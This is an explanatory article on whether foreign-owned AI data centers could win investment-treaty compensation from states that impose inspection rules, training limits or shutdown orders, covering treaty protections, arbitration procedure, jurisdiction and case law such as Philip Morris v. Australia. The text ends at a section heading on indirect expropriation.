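# Investment treaties and AI safety rules: can foreign owners of data centers claim compensation?

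## Investment treaties, foreign-owned data centers and the AI rules in question

An investment treaty is an agreement between states about how each will treat investors from the other. If a government breaks it, the investor can usually claim compensation before an international tribunal, without relying on that government's courts. Most of these treaties bind just two countries, and others form chapters of larger trade agreements. *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, counts at least 2,608 in force, based on the database of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development.

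Many of the best-known claims under these treaties concern mines, oil fields and power plants, but data centers are now a major form of investment too. They made up more than a fifth of the world's greenfield investment (projects that investors build from scratch) in 2025, according to UNCTAD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026). Google has committed $15 billion to a single AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India. Governments have started to write rules for the most powerful AI systems, and some lawmakers and researchers want stricter rules that would let officials inspect the computers, limit what anyone may train on them, or require them to be switched off. A foreign company that owns the computers may have a claim against the state for its losses from such a rule.

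No tribunal has ruled on that yet. The answer has to come from the wording of the treaties and from disputes in older industries.

### What states promise investors

Treaty wording varies, but Quinn Emanuel lists six typical promises. The first is that the state will pay compensation if it expropriates an investor's property. This covers outright seizure and *indirect expropriation*, a measure that leaves the owner's title intact but has an effect equivalent to taking the property. The second is *fair and equitable treatment* (FET), a standard against arbitrary, unfair or inconsistent conduct by the state. The third, "full protection and security", mostly means protecting the investment from physical harm, though lawyers have tried to stretch it to cyberattacks. The fourth, national treatment, means treating foreigners no worse than locals in similar circumstances, and the fifth, most-favored-nation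 treatment, means treating them no worse than investors from a third country. The sixth is that investors may move their money in and out.

A few newer trade agreements also forbid states from imposing certain conditions on doing business, such as requiring a company to hand over its technology. This ban could apply if a state demanded access to an AI company's models as a condition of approval, according to Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026) in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, a report from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) and the law firm Cooley.

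A state bound by an investment treaty may normally still regulate for the public welfare, in good faith and without discrimination, even if investors lose money as a result. Lawyers call this the *police powers doctrine*. Many treaties also contain exceptions for security or public order. Most of the argument in a case about an AI safety rule would be about how far the doctrine and these exceptions reach.

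Whether a data center counts as an "investment" should be a much easier question. Treaties tend to define the word broadly, and Lightfoot and colleagues conclude that data centers technology companies build or lease abroad would qualify under most bilateral treaties. No published award has settled whether user data qualifies. The harder threshold question is usually who the investor is, because a company needs the right nationality to use a given treaty.

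### From notice to award

An investor starts a claim by notifying the state in writing that a dispute exists. Most treaties then require a waiting period of some months so that the two sides can negotiate. Some disputes go no further. Uber sent Colombia a notice in December 2019, after the authorities moved against its ride-hailing service. A few months later a Colombian appeals court revoked the order against the service, and Lightfoot and colleagues found no sign that Uber ever registered a claim.

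If talks fail, the investor files a request for arbitration. Many requests go to ICSID, the World Bank body that handles these cases under its own convention. Others follow the rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, or go through institutions such as the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce. The state generally consented to arbitration in advance, in the treaty itself, so it cannot stop the case by saying that it never agreed to this particular one. This standing consent is the unusual feature of investor-state arbitration, also called investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS).

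A tribunal usually has three arbitrators. The investor picks one, the state picks another, and the two sides agree on a president or leave the choice to an outside authority. The state often begins by disputing the tribunal's jurisdiction, arguing, for example, that the claimant has the wrong nationality or holds nothing that the treaty covers. If the claim survives, both sides file long written arguments, documents and reports from valuation experts, and the tribunal holds a hearing. It then decides whether the state broke the treaty and, if so, what it owes, either in one award or in two stages.

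Investment treaty arbitration is slow. After Germany decided in 2011 to speed up its exit from nuclear power, Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company with two affected plants, filed a claim at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). The two sides did not settle until March 2021.

An ICSID award cannot be appealed. A special committee can annul it, but only on narrow grounds, such as a serious departure from a basic rule of procedure. Courts in the country where the arbitration has its legal seat can review non-ICSID awards, but their review is similarly limited.

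Under the ICSID Convention, an award binds the parties to the dispute, and no rule extends it to similar cases brought by other investors. Each tribunal is formed to decide one case under one treaty, and then dissolves. In practice, though, lawyers on both sides cite earlier awards extensively, and arbitrators take them seriously. The tribunal in *Saipem v. Bangladesh* (2007) said that earlier decisions did not bind it, but that it should follow a consistent line of them unless it had compelling grounds not to.

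Investment tribunals often rule inconsistently. In 2013 and 2014, Italy cut back support that it had guaranteed to solar plants for twenty years, and tariffs for existing plants fell by 17 to 25 percent. Foreign investors sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment treaty for the energy sector. The law firm Quinn Emanuel counts at least six awards on the merits, some for the investors and some for Italy. Applying energy or mining awards to AI data centers is therefore uncertain for two reasons. The earlier awards may conflict with each other, and a new tribunal may not accept the comparison.

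### Why the remedy is usually money

An investor that wins a treaty case usually receives compensation, Quinn Emanuel explains, rather than an order to issue a permit or reverse legislation, so the rule normally stays in place. Part of the reason is that Article 54 of the ICSID Convention obliges every member state to enforce an award's *pecuniary* obligations as if they came from a final judgment of its own courts, but provides no such mechanism for an order to repeal a statute. Some treaties, including those based on the current US model, also limit tribunals to awarding damages and the return of property, and even then they let the state pay instead of returning the property.

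A state that loses can therefore keep its rule and pay compensation. Germany did roughly this when it agreed to pay Vattenfall €1.425 billion and went ahead with its nuclear phase-out. Similarly, an award over an AI safety rule would not switch a dangerous system back on. But the compensation could be high, and a government that expects to pay it may decide not to pass the rule at all, an effect lawyers call *regulatory chill*.

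States usually pay when they lose. Quinn Emanuel cites an ICSID study of awards through 2021 in which states complied voluntarily or settled in about 90 percent of the damages awards with a known outcome. Investors with unpaid ICSID awards can pursue a state's commercial assets in any other member state. They can enforce non-ICSID awards under the New York Convention, which has more than 170 members and gives courts somewhat more room to refuse. Spain is the conspicuous holdout. After it lost many cases over its solar and wind tariffs, its unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in a single year, and it owed at least $1.3 billion.

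### Who owns what in a data center

The buildings, the chips and the AI models at a data center very often belong to different companies. Sometimes one company owns all three, as when a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company) builds a campus, fills it with its own chips and trains its own models there.

The landowner may only collect rent. The operator runs the building, including its power supply, cooling and security. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute*, another law firm's client alert, describes two common arrangements. In one, a technology company's subsidiary owns or leases the site. In the other, a specialist developer or "colocation provider" owns the project and leases capacity to technology companies as tenants. The chips may belong to a separate company, because financiers sometimes put equipment into one and lend against it. The AI developer, which trains the model, may be the tenant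 or may rent from the tenant. Banks, private credit funds and bondholders finance these parties. Quinn Emanuel gives Meta's $30 billion Hyperion vehicle as an example of how elaborate the financing has become.

*Compute owner* is a convenient name for a company that owns the data center or the AI chips in it, whatever else it does.

These divisions matter because a safety rule may apply to one party while the loss falls on another. A ban on large training runs, for example, would probably apply to the AI developer, but who bears the loss would depend on the developer's rental terms with the compute owner. If the developer has promised to pay a fixed rent for ten years, it keeps paying, and the owner may lose nothing until the lease ends or the developer goes bankrupt. If the developer rents by the month, it can leave, and the owner has idle machines almost at once.

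One party's treaty protection does not extend to others in the chain. Quinn Emanuel stresses that lawyers must check each company separately, along with the particular asset it holds. A lender, for example, cannot assume that it has a claim because its borrower has one. Many treaties list loans and bonds as protected investments, but some exclude particular kinds of debt.

### The three safety measures and their nearest real counterparts

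An *inspection rule* gives officials access to a data center, which could mean the building, the chips, the records of what ran on them or the models stored there. A *training limit* caps or bans large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but leaves the machines free for other work, such as serving finished models to users. A *shutdown order* requires the owner to switch the data center off, temporarily or permanently.

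The closest law in force is the EU AI Act of 2024, but its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to the companies that put those models on the market rather than to data center owners. The European Commission can demand documents from these companies. It can also evaluate a model itself, and can request access through a programming interface or even to source code to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026. They resemble an inspection rule and a shutdown order, but they apply to the model, and the data center could continue running other work. The Act does not limit training as such, though a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

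Italy's AI law has been in force since October 2025 and South Korea's since January 2026. Eftekhar describes both as prohibiting some uses of AI and attaching conditions to others, so they affect data centers even less directly.

Real limits on training appear only in bills. The most sweeping is the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which is not law. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by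 Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that penalties would include up to 20 years in prison.

The same bill contains something close to a shutdown order. It would forbid anyone to develop, *possess*, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that works from the bill's text, argues that by the sponsors' description this covers models already in use. If so, a company with such a model on its servers would have to stop running it and get rid of it. The servers could in principle be used for other work, but the owner of a data center built around one developer's frontier models might struggle to find any.

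Two other Senate bills bear on inspections. Josh Hawley's proposal of September 2025 would require the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems for dangerous behavior and would fine companies that refuse to comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Sanders's data center moratorium bill, introduced on March 25 (U.S. Senate, 2026), would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would also give the Department of Energy subpoena and inspection powers, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Neither bill has become law, and both, like the superintelligence bill, will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. Casar has already called for a narrower bill in the next Congress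 that would target AI that designs better AI.

The most intrusive proposals for data centers come from researchers who want to verify how companies use their chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sketches one way to do it. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in their memory, and the company would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips fit the record, which would make a large training run hard to hide. This is only a research design, but interest in something like it has reached Congress. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", as Roll Call reported. Under a scheme like Shavit's, the compute owner would give inspectors access to its building and hardware, even if it had never trained a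 model itself.

The only one of these laws with real powers over frontier models is aimed at AI developers, and the measures that would bind compute owners most directly have not taken effect.

### A $10 billion example

An example with invented numbers helps show how differently the three measures would affect an owner. Suppose a company from State A owns a data center in State C through a holding company in State B. State C is the *host state*, where the investment is. The *home state* could be State A or State B, depending on which company brings the claim and what treaties exist.

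The data center cost $10 billion, of which $6 billion went to chips and $4 billion to the site and its power supply. The owner rents out the capacity and earns $3 billion a year in operating cash flow, half from training and half from serving models. State C acts after two years.

An inspection rule costs the owner 2 percent of cash flow in staff time, security and interrupted work. Under a training limit, the owner loses its training business, worth $1.5 billion a year, but rents out the same machines for serving models at 60 percent of the earlier return, which brings in $900 million. The net loss is $600 million a year, or 20 percent of total cash flow. A shutdown order eliminates all cash flow while it is in force, which may be for 18 months or permanently.

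By the time State C acts, the owner has taken in $6 billion, which is $4 billion less than it spent. The last column shows how long the owner would need to earn back that $4 billion from the day the measure takes effect. Without a new rule, it would need 16 months.

| Measure | Cash flow lost | Cash flow left per year | Time to earn back the last $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rule | $60 million a year (2%) | $2.94 billion | just over 16 months |
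| Training limit | $600 million a year (20%) | $2.4 billion | 20 months |
| Shutdown for 18 months | $4.5 billion in total | none, then $3 billion | 34 months |
| Permanent shutdown | $3 billion a year (100%) | none | never, from operations |

This rough calculation ignores interest and assumes that the data center earns as much in its fifth year as in its first. That assumption overstates later earnings, because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out. The 18-month closure would therefore hurt the owner more than the calculation suggests, since the data center would reopen with older chips when better ones were available. Even a permanent closure need not wipe out the whole $10 billion, because the owner can sell the chips if export rules allow it, although a substation is harder to move.

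The estimated loss also depends heavily on the 60 percent figure. If demand for serving models is strong, the owner might re-let its training capacity at nearly the old price and lose very little. If every other data center in State C tries to do the same in the same month, 60 percent could be too high.

### How few technology cases there are

Academic interest in how investment treaties affect AI regulation is recent. McLaughlin (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, called the subject "uncharted territory". The article sorted AI regulation into four types: limits on market access, restrictions on data, government use of automated decisions, and demands for transparency about algorithms. It had no separate category for caps on training runs. By March 2026, Eftekhar's list of measures that might provoke a claim included limits on AI training, the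 suspension of platforms, and the closure of data centers for environmental reasons.

The best count of actual disputes is in the BIICL and Cooley report by Lightfoot and colleagues. They searched two databases, added cases by hand, and list 14 technology disputes going back to 2003, including Uber's, which never got past a notice of dispute. Technology disputes are a tiny share of the well over a thousand known treaty claims that investors have brought across all industries.

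Nine of the 14 cases were still pending when the report came out. Of the rest, IBM settled with Ecuador for $3.5 million, Unisys's case against Argentina ended without an award, and Fibranet, a Guatemalan telecom company, settled with El Salvador for no payment. Only one case, a dispute over Colombia's ".co" internet domain, had ended in a decision on the claim itself. The state won, but one decision is hardly enough to show how such claims usually end.

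None of the 14 cases challenges an AI safety rule. Most concern contracts that a government declined to renew, unpaid bills or criminal investigations, rather than new regulation. The closest to such a challenge are probably Huawei's claim against Sweden, which excluded the company from its 5G networks on security grounds, and a Canadian dispute in which the owners of a seismic data company object that the government disclosed their data.

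The report's sources run to February 2026. Two later publications, Quinn Emanuel's note from June and WilmerHale's alert from September, warn that data center claims are likely, but neither names one that an investor has filed, over AI safety or anything else. Both law firms advise potential claimants, so they have strong reason to mention any such case they know of, and some reason to overstate the likelihood of more. However, early-stage disputes can stay private, and an investor could have sent a government a notice letter without the public knowing.

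## Which compute owners can bring a claim

A tribunal must decide whether it can hear a case before it considers whether a safety rule broke a treaty. The owner needs a treaty in force between its home state and the host state, and the host state must have consented to arbitration. The owner must also count as an investor of its home state and hold a protected investment in the host state's territory. The countries that own and host much of the world's AI computing power have few usable treaties with one another, even though many investment treaties are in force.

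### A treaty in force

American cloud companies are the most prominent foreign owners of data centers, and investment treaties protect them in some countries but not others. The table is based on the treaty texts.

| Owner's home state | Host state | Can the owner start ISDS? | For which breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | EU members | Only in nine central and eastern members, such as Poland and Romania; not in Ireland, Germany, France, the Netherlands or Sweden | Direct and indirect expropriation, FET, discrimination |
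| United States | United Arab Emirates | No treaty | None |
| United States | India | No treaty | None |
| United States | Canada | Not for new disputes | None |
| United States | Mexico | Yes, after going to local courts | Direct expropriation, discrimination |
| United States | South Korea | Yes | Direct and indirect expropriation, discrimination, minimum standard of treatment |
| Singapore | United States | Yes | Direct and indirect expropriation, discrimination, minimum standard of treatment |
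| Japan | United States | No treaty with ISDS | None |

NAFTA, the North American trade agreement in force from 1994 to 2020, gave investors broad rights to arbitrate. Its successor, the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, abolished those rights between the United States and Canada and sharply reduced them between the United States and Mexico. A US owner in Mexico must normally go to the Mexican courts first, and either get a final decision or wait 30 months. It can then arbitrate only over discrimination or *direct* expropriation. A shutdown order leaves the owner's title intact, so it could at most be *indirect* expropriation, which the owner could not take to arbitration even if the order wiped out the entire value of the $10 billion data center in the worked example. Investors with certain federal contracts, in sectors such as oil, power and telecommunications, keep fuller rights, but the owner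 of an ordinary commercial data center would not qualify.

The new agreement gave investors three more years, until mid-2023, to file claims under the old NAFTA rules for investments they already had. Tribunals have continued to decide claims filed in time, as *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026, Transnational Dispute Management copy) shows, but a data center owner with a new complaint is too late to file under those rules.

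South Korea offers US owners much more, although Lightfoot and colleagues point out that the Korea–US agreement ties fair treatment to the narrower minimum standard of customary law. US investors in the online retailer Coupang have already threatened Korea with a claim under the agreement. It also gives a Korean owner of a data center in Texas the same rights against the United States.

Few other large foreign owners can bring a treaty claim. Japan, Britain, Germany and the UAE all have companies or funds that invest in American data centers, but none has a treaty that would let them take the United States to arbitration. If Congress passed something like the superintelligence bill, Singaporean and Korean owners could bring treaty claims, while owners from these four countries would have to rely on US courts and the constitutional protection of property.

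A recent treaty may protect owners less than an old one. The India–UAE treaty of 2024 requires an Emirati owner in India to pursue local remedies for three years before arbitrating. It also prohibits a short list of serious abuses, such as denial of justice, instead of making a general promise of fair treatment.

### Consent to arbitration

A state must consent in writing to arbitration at ICSID. *Salini Costruttori S.p.A. and Italstrade S.p.A. v. Kingdom of Morocco* (2001), an ICSID decision about two Italian companies that built a stretch of Moroccan highway, says this consent can come from a contract with the investor, a national law, or a treaty. A government trying to attract a large AI campus may well sign a contract with an arbitration clause. The owner can then bring a claim without a treaty, though mainly over the promises in the contract.

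National law is the basis for a claim that owners most easily overlook. UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025) counts 132 investment laws in force. About 17 percent consent to arbitration in advance, so any investor the law covers can file a claim, while 31 percent leave the state free to agree or refuse each time. Some laws attach conditions, such as going to local courts first, and some are so vague that it is hard to tell whether the state consented. By mid-2025, investors had invoked investment laws in at least 99 known cases, and in 39 they relied on nothing else. Nine in ten of the cases were against developing economies. Kazakhstan has faced ten cases, so a US company with a data center there has more reason to read the local investment law than a US company with one in Canada.

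An owner based in one EU country has difficulty bringing a claim against another because EU law overrides the states' consent to arbitration. In *Achmea* (2018), a Dutch insurer had won €22.1 million from Slovakia under a bilateral treaty. The EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law, because a tribunal might have to interpret that law and could not refer questions to the Court. *Komstroy* (2021) extended this reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty, although the dispute was between a Ukrainian electricity supplier and Moldova, neither in the EU. Most member states have since agreed to end the bilateral treaties among themselves.

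Arbitrators have mostly kept hearing claims by EU investors against EU states anyway. Australia's High Court has recognized one of the resulting awards against Spain, but courts inside the EU will not enforce them, which is largely why Spain has accumulated unpaid awards. This kind of claim is therefore probably worth little to a compute owner unless the state has assets outside the EU. A US company that holds a German data center through a Dutch subsidiary gains nothing from the arrangement, because the United States has no investment treaty with Germany and EU law obstructs a claim by the Dutch company.

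An investor can sometimes rely on the host state's consent to arbitration in another treaty. Investors have argued that a most-favored-nation clause lets them use an arbitration forum that the host state has offered to investors from a third country, but tribunals have disagreed about this. The tribunal in *Garanti Koza v. Turkmenistan* (2013) let a British investor use ICSID arbitration that Turkmenistan had offered in a different treaty. The tribunal in *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005) refused to import an arbitration clause from another treaty, holding that the states must have left no doubt that they intended this.

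*Same but Different* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) describes a case in which Sweden's Supreme Court ruled for the investor on June 26, 2026. Zaza Okuashvili, a citizen of both Britain and Georgia, wanted to sue Georgia over its enforcement of tax debts against his company. The UK–Georgia treaty offered only ICSID, which does not hear claims by citizens against their own state. Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg also offered arbitration in Stockholm. The Court held that a most-favored-nation clause can in principle supply consent to that other forum, and that a choice of forums is generally more favorable than a single one. However, the investor must accept all the terms of the borrowed mechanism, including any conditions stricter than those in the original treaty. The Court sent the case back to determine whether Okuashvili met those conditions.

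The most-favored-nation clause in the UK–Georgia treaty was unusual in explicitly covering the article on arbitration, and vaguer wording might have led to a different result. The ruling still matters because 121 bilateral treaties give Sweden or the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce some role in investor disputes. It could help a compute owner whose treaty offers an inconvenient forum, but not a US owner in the UAE, who has no treaty and therefore no such clause to invoke.

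### A qualifying investor

Many treaties treat a company as a national of the state where it is registered, whoever owns it. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), two of the three arbitrators accepted a Lithuanian company as a foreign investor although Ukrainians owned 99 percent of it. The tribunal's president dissented, arguing that the arbitration system existed to protect foreign capital. State-owned companies can usually bring claims too, as the claim by Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall against Germany suggests. This matters for the Gulf funds now buying into data centers.

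This makes holding companies valuable. Suppose in the worked example State A has no treaty with State C, but State B does. The holding company in State B owns the data center, so it can bring the claim in its own name, and the group in State A benefits. Lawyers call this *treaty shopping*. For example, a US company could try this by owning a UAE data center through a British company, because Britain has had an investment treaty with the UAE since the early 1990s. If State A also has a treaty with State C, the parent company may be able to claim too, because many treaties protect investments that an investor owns "directly or indirectly".

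Some treaties restrict the practice with a *denial of benefits* clause. The clause in the Korea–US agreement lets the host state refuse protection to a company that has no substantial business activities in its supposed home state and is owned or controlled by people from a third country or from the host state itself. "Substantial business activities" has no fixed measure. Having an office, employees and real decision-making in the home state would help, but a mailbox would not be enough. The companies that financiers set up only to hold AI chips and borrow against them look vulnerable because they often have no staff.

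*Pac Rim v. El Salvador* shows how such a clause can work. In 2007, a Canadian-owned mining group moved its holding company from the Cayman Islands to Nevada, which made the company American on paper. After El Salvador blocked the group's gold mine, the company brought a claim under the Central American trade agreement with the United States. The tribunal let El Salvador deny the company the benefits of that agreement because it did little beyond holding shares. The tribunal then heard the case under El Salvador's own investment law, as UNCTAD recounts. The company sought more than $314 million but lost because it had never met the legal requirements for a mining concession.

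El Salvador invoked the clause only after the company had filed its claim, and the tribunal allowed this. The *Plama* tribunal, applying the Energy Charter Treaty, held that a state could deny benefits only for the future. An owner cannot be sure which view its tribunal would take.

#### Philip Morris and the timing of a restructuring

Even without a denial of benefits clause, a tribunal can reject a claim because the investor acquired its nationality too late. In the leading case, Australia's prime minister, Kevin Rudd, and his health minister announced on April 29, 2010 that cigarettes would have to be sold in plain packaging, according to Dorsey's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd HK v Commonwealth Australia* (2016). Philip Morris International, an American group, held its Australian business through a Swiss company at the time, and the US–Australia trade agreement has no investor arbitration. In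 early 2011 the group reorganized, and Philip Morris Asia, in Hong Kong, became the sole owner of the shares in the Australian subsidiaries, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia*. Hong Kong had an investment treaty with Australia.

Australia's Parliament passed the packaging law on November 21, 2011. IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights* notes that Philip Morris Asia served its notice of arbitration the same day, arguing that Australia had expropriated its trademarks and other intellectual property. The big tobacco companies also challenged the law in Australia's High Court and lost in 2012.

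In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015), the arbitrators held that an investor abuses its rights if it restructures to gain treaty protection when a specific dispute is already foreseeable. A dispute is foreseeable once there is a reasonable prospect that the measure in question will materialize, even if the measure is not certain or even probable. The arbitrators did not decide whether plain packaging broke the treaty.

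Philip Morris responded that the law was not foreseeable in early 2011, because Rudd had lost office and his party had lost its majority. The tribunal replied that the government had announced its policy unequivocally and never backed away from it. Philip Morris also said that it had reorganized for tax and business reasons. The tribunal found the evidence unconvincing and concluded that the main purpose of the reorganization, and perhaps the only one, was to bring this claim. The reasoning became public in May 2016, when the Permanent Court of Arbitration announced the award's release in *Tribunal Publishes Redacted Version of Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2016).

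The award does not forbid treaty shopping as such. In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), an oil company had put a Dutch holding company above its Venezuelan projects, partly to gain access to arbitration. The tribunal thought this perfectly legitimate for future disputes and let the claim over a later nationalization proceed. It would not hear complaints about tax and royalty increases that the company was already disputing when it restructured.

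The timing of government announcements could therefore matter a great deal to compute owners. An owner is probably safe if it sets up its State B company before it builds, or years before State C considers a shutdown power, but probably not if it does so a month after State C's government publishes a plan to close large data centers. An opposition bill with little chance of passing is harder to judge, because it names the measure, as the superintelligence bill in Congress does, but a tribunal might doubt that it yet had a "reasonable prospect" of becoming law.

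Buyers may also be unable to claim over government actions that predate their purchase. After Westmoreland Coal went bankrupt, a new company formed by its creditors took over its Canadian mines and pursued a claim over Alberta's earlier move away from coal power. The tribunal in *Westmoreland Mining Holdings LLC v. Government of Canada* (2022) declined to hear it because the new company had not owned the mines when Alberta acted. The original company had to bring its own case, which led to a separate ICSID award, *Westmoreland Coal Company v. Government of Canada* (2024). Data centers carry a lot of debt, and a shutdown order could easily bankrupt one. Lenders that then took over the site might be unable to claim compensation for the order.

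### A covered investment

An owner bringing a claim at ICSID must pass what Dimitropoulos, in *Investment law and the digital economy*, calls a "double-barrelled" test. Its asset must be an investment under both the treaty's definition and Article 25 of the ICSID Convention. Article 25 does not define the term, so many tribunals apply the criteria from *Salini*.

Morocco had argued that the Italians' highway contract was merely one for services. The tribunal disagreed, and looked for four things:

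- **A contribution.** The companies had brought know-how, equipment and staff, and had taken out loans to pay for the work.
- **Duration.** The work took 36 months, and legal scholars put the minimum at somewhere from two to five years.
- **Risk.** Labor costs might rise, for instance, or the client might end the contract early.
- **A contribution to the host state's economic development.** The tribunal took this one from the Convention's preamble.

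The *Salini* tribunal said that the criteria for an investment depend on each other, so a tribunal should weigh them together. Dimitropoulos notes that only some tribunals follow *Salini*. Lightfoot and colleagues report that tribunals outside ICSID have tended to require contribution, duration and risk, but not economic development.

A data center building with its own substation easily qualifies as an investment. Chips also qualify if their owner installs them in State C and earns money from them there for several years. Merely selling chips to a local operator would not make Nvidia an investor in State C, even if the operator later had to switch them off. The *Salini* tribunal mentioned that ICSID had once refused even to register a dispute about a simple sale. A chip owner that moved its machines from country to country every few months would also struggle to show that its investment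 lasted long enough.

Whether leases, permits and loans count as investments depends more on the treaty. The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda lists all three, but also requires an asset to have the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital or the assumption of risk. A tenant with a ten-year lease and its own servers in the data center should meet that requirement, but a customer renting by the month probably would not. A building or power permit has little value on its own, but tribunals often look at a project as a whole, so an owner would normally claim for the permit, land and equipment together. Under NAFTA, a loan to an unrelated company counted only if its original term was at least three years.

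Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are less certain to count as an investment. They might qualify as intellectual property or a trade secret, and many treaties cover "every kind of asset". Lightfoot and colleagues say that software and similar digital assets could be covered but that no tribunal has tested this. Some treaties, such as those between Canada and Peru and between Mexico and China, have closed lists of covered assets, which leave less room to include weights. The closest precedent in *Data in Dispute* (Tordesillas Rodríguez and Yazbeck Morell, 2024) is *Bridgestone v. Panama*, in which a registered trademark counted as an investment because the company had consistently put capital into it. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model could make a similar argument, but the compute owner usually could not, since it only stores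 the tenant's weights.

Tordesillas Rodríguez and Yazbeck Morell see four ways for data to qualify as an investment: as an asset in itself, through contracts for its use, through intellectual property rights in it, or as part of the value of a business. The last looks safest for a company with a real business in the host state, because nearly every treaty counts shares in a company as an investment. *Einarsson v. Canada*, a dispute over seismic data, may soon test whether data qualifies as an asset in itself. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Einarsson v. Canada and Data as Asset in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (2023) calls it the first investor-state case about data. The tribunal held its hearing in March 2025, and the Government of Canada's case page, *Theodore David Einarsson, Harold Paul Einarsson and Russell John Einarsson*, lists the claim as still active.

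The owner must usually have acquired the asset legally, whatever its type. The Morocco–Italy treaty covered assets invested in accordance with the host state's laws, and the *Salini* tribunal read such wording as meant to exclude illegal investments. An owner that had smuggled its chips into State C, or had built without a license, might lose its protection before the tribunal considered the arguments about AI safety.

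### A link to the host state's territory

The owner of a building in State C can readily meet a requirement that the investment be in State C's territory. An AI developer that trains its models in the same building from an office in State A, and pays for the computing time as a service, can have serious difficulty meeting it, because its staff, offices and most of its spending are in State A. This is so even though a training limit would stop the developer's work and it might lose more than the building's owner.

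Two NAFTA cases suggest that such a developer would have trouble bringing a claim. In *Bayview v. Mexico* (UNCTAD), 46 American claimants, including 17 irrigation districts, complained that Mexico had captured more water from the Rio Grande system than a 1944 treaty allowed, for the benefit of Mexican farmers. Their farms and irrigation works depended on the water, and they argued that they owned rights to it while it was still in Mexico.

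The tribunal dismissed the claim. According to Transnational Dispute Management's *Bayview Irrigation District and others v. United Mexican States* (2007), the claimants had substantial investments, but in Texas, and the arbitrators reasoned that the agreement protected *foreign* investment. In their view, if harm from across the border were enough, every Mexican with a business in Mexico could bring a claim over any US law that hurt it. They thought states would have said so clearly if they had wanted such a sweeping result. They added that a company does not become an investor in another country by depending on goods supplied from there. A developer that depends on computing power from State C is in much the same position.

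Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic drugs, had stronger ties to the country it sued. It wanted to sell versions of an antidepressant and a cholesterol drug in the United States, and complained about decisions of US courts and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It had written applications thousands of pages long solely for the American market. It had also bought ingredients from US suppliers, used an American affiliate as its agent and distributor, and paid American lawyers.

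ICSID's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* explains why none of this amounted to an investment in the United States. Apotex developed, made and tested its drugs outside the country and exported them there. Its applications might be property for some purposes, but in substance they were requests for a revocable permission to export. Heavy regulation by the FDA did not turn a Canadian product into an American investment. The purchases, the agent and the lawsuits only supported a business in Canada. The tribunal observed that Apotex could have put its factories or laboratories in the United States but had chosen not to.

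Apotex's case is an imperfect analogy for a remote developer's, because Apotex was sending goods into the host state, whereas the developer would be buying a service there and its model weights would be stored on machines in State C. NAFTA also defined investment in unusual detail and excluded claims to money arising solely from ordinary cross-border sales. Tribunals under other treaties have been more generous. Lightfoot and colleagues cite *SGS v. Philippines*, in which an inspection company did most of its work abroad but qualified because it had a liaison office with local staff. They also cite a case in which a French bank's loans to Dominican borrowers counted as investments in the Dominican Republic.

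A developer could therefore improve its chances by opening a subsidiary in State C, buying its own servers or signing a long lease for a dedicated hall. Without a step like these, a training limit might leave nobody with a good claim during a long fixed-rent contract, because no treaty would protect the developer that bears the loss, and the owner that is protected would have lost nothing.

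## When a safety rule counts as indirect expropriation

An owner with a usable treaty will probably claim expropriation, among other things, because a state that expropriates property must pay for it even if it had a good reason. NAFTA, whose wording was typical, let a government expropriate only if it acted for a public purpose, did not discriminate, followed due process and paid compensation. If a tribunal classes a shutdown order as expropriation, State C gains little by proving that the order was wise.

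None of the three safety measures would transfer a data center to the state, so the owner would have to show indirect expropriation. Tribunals generally agree that this requires a severe loss, which lawyers call *substantial deprivation*. They disagree about how much the state's reasons matter once the loss is severe. Some tribunals have looked only at the effect on the owner, and some have weighed that effect against the purpose of the measure. Others have held that genuine regulation for the public welfare is not expropriation, even if the owner loses nearly everything.

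### Looking only at the effect: Metalclad v. Mexico

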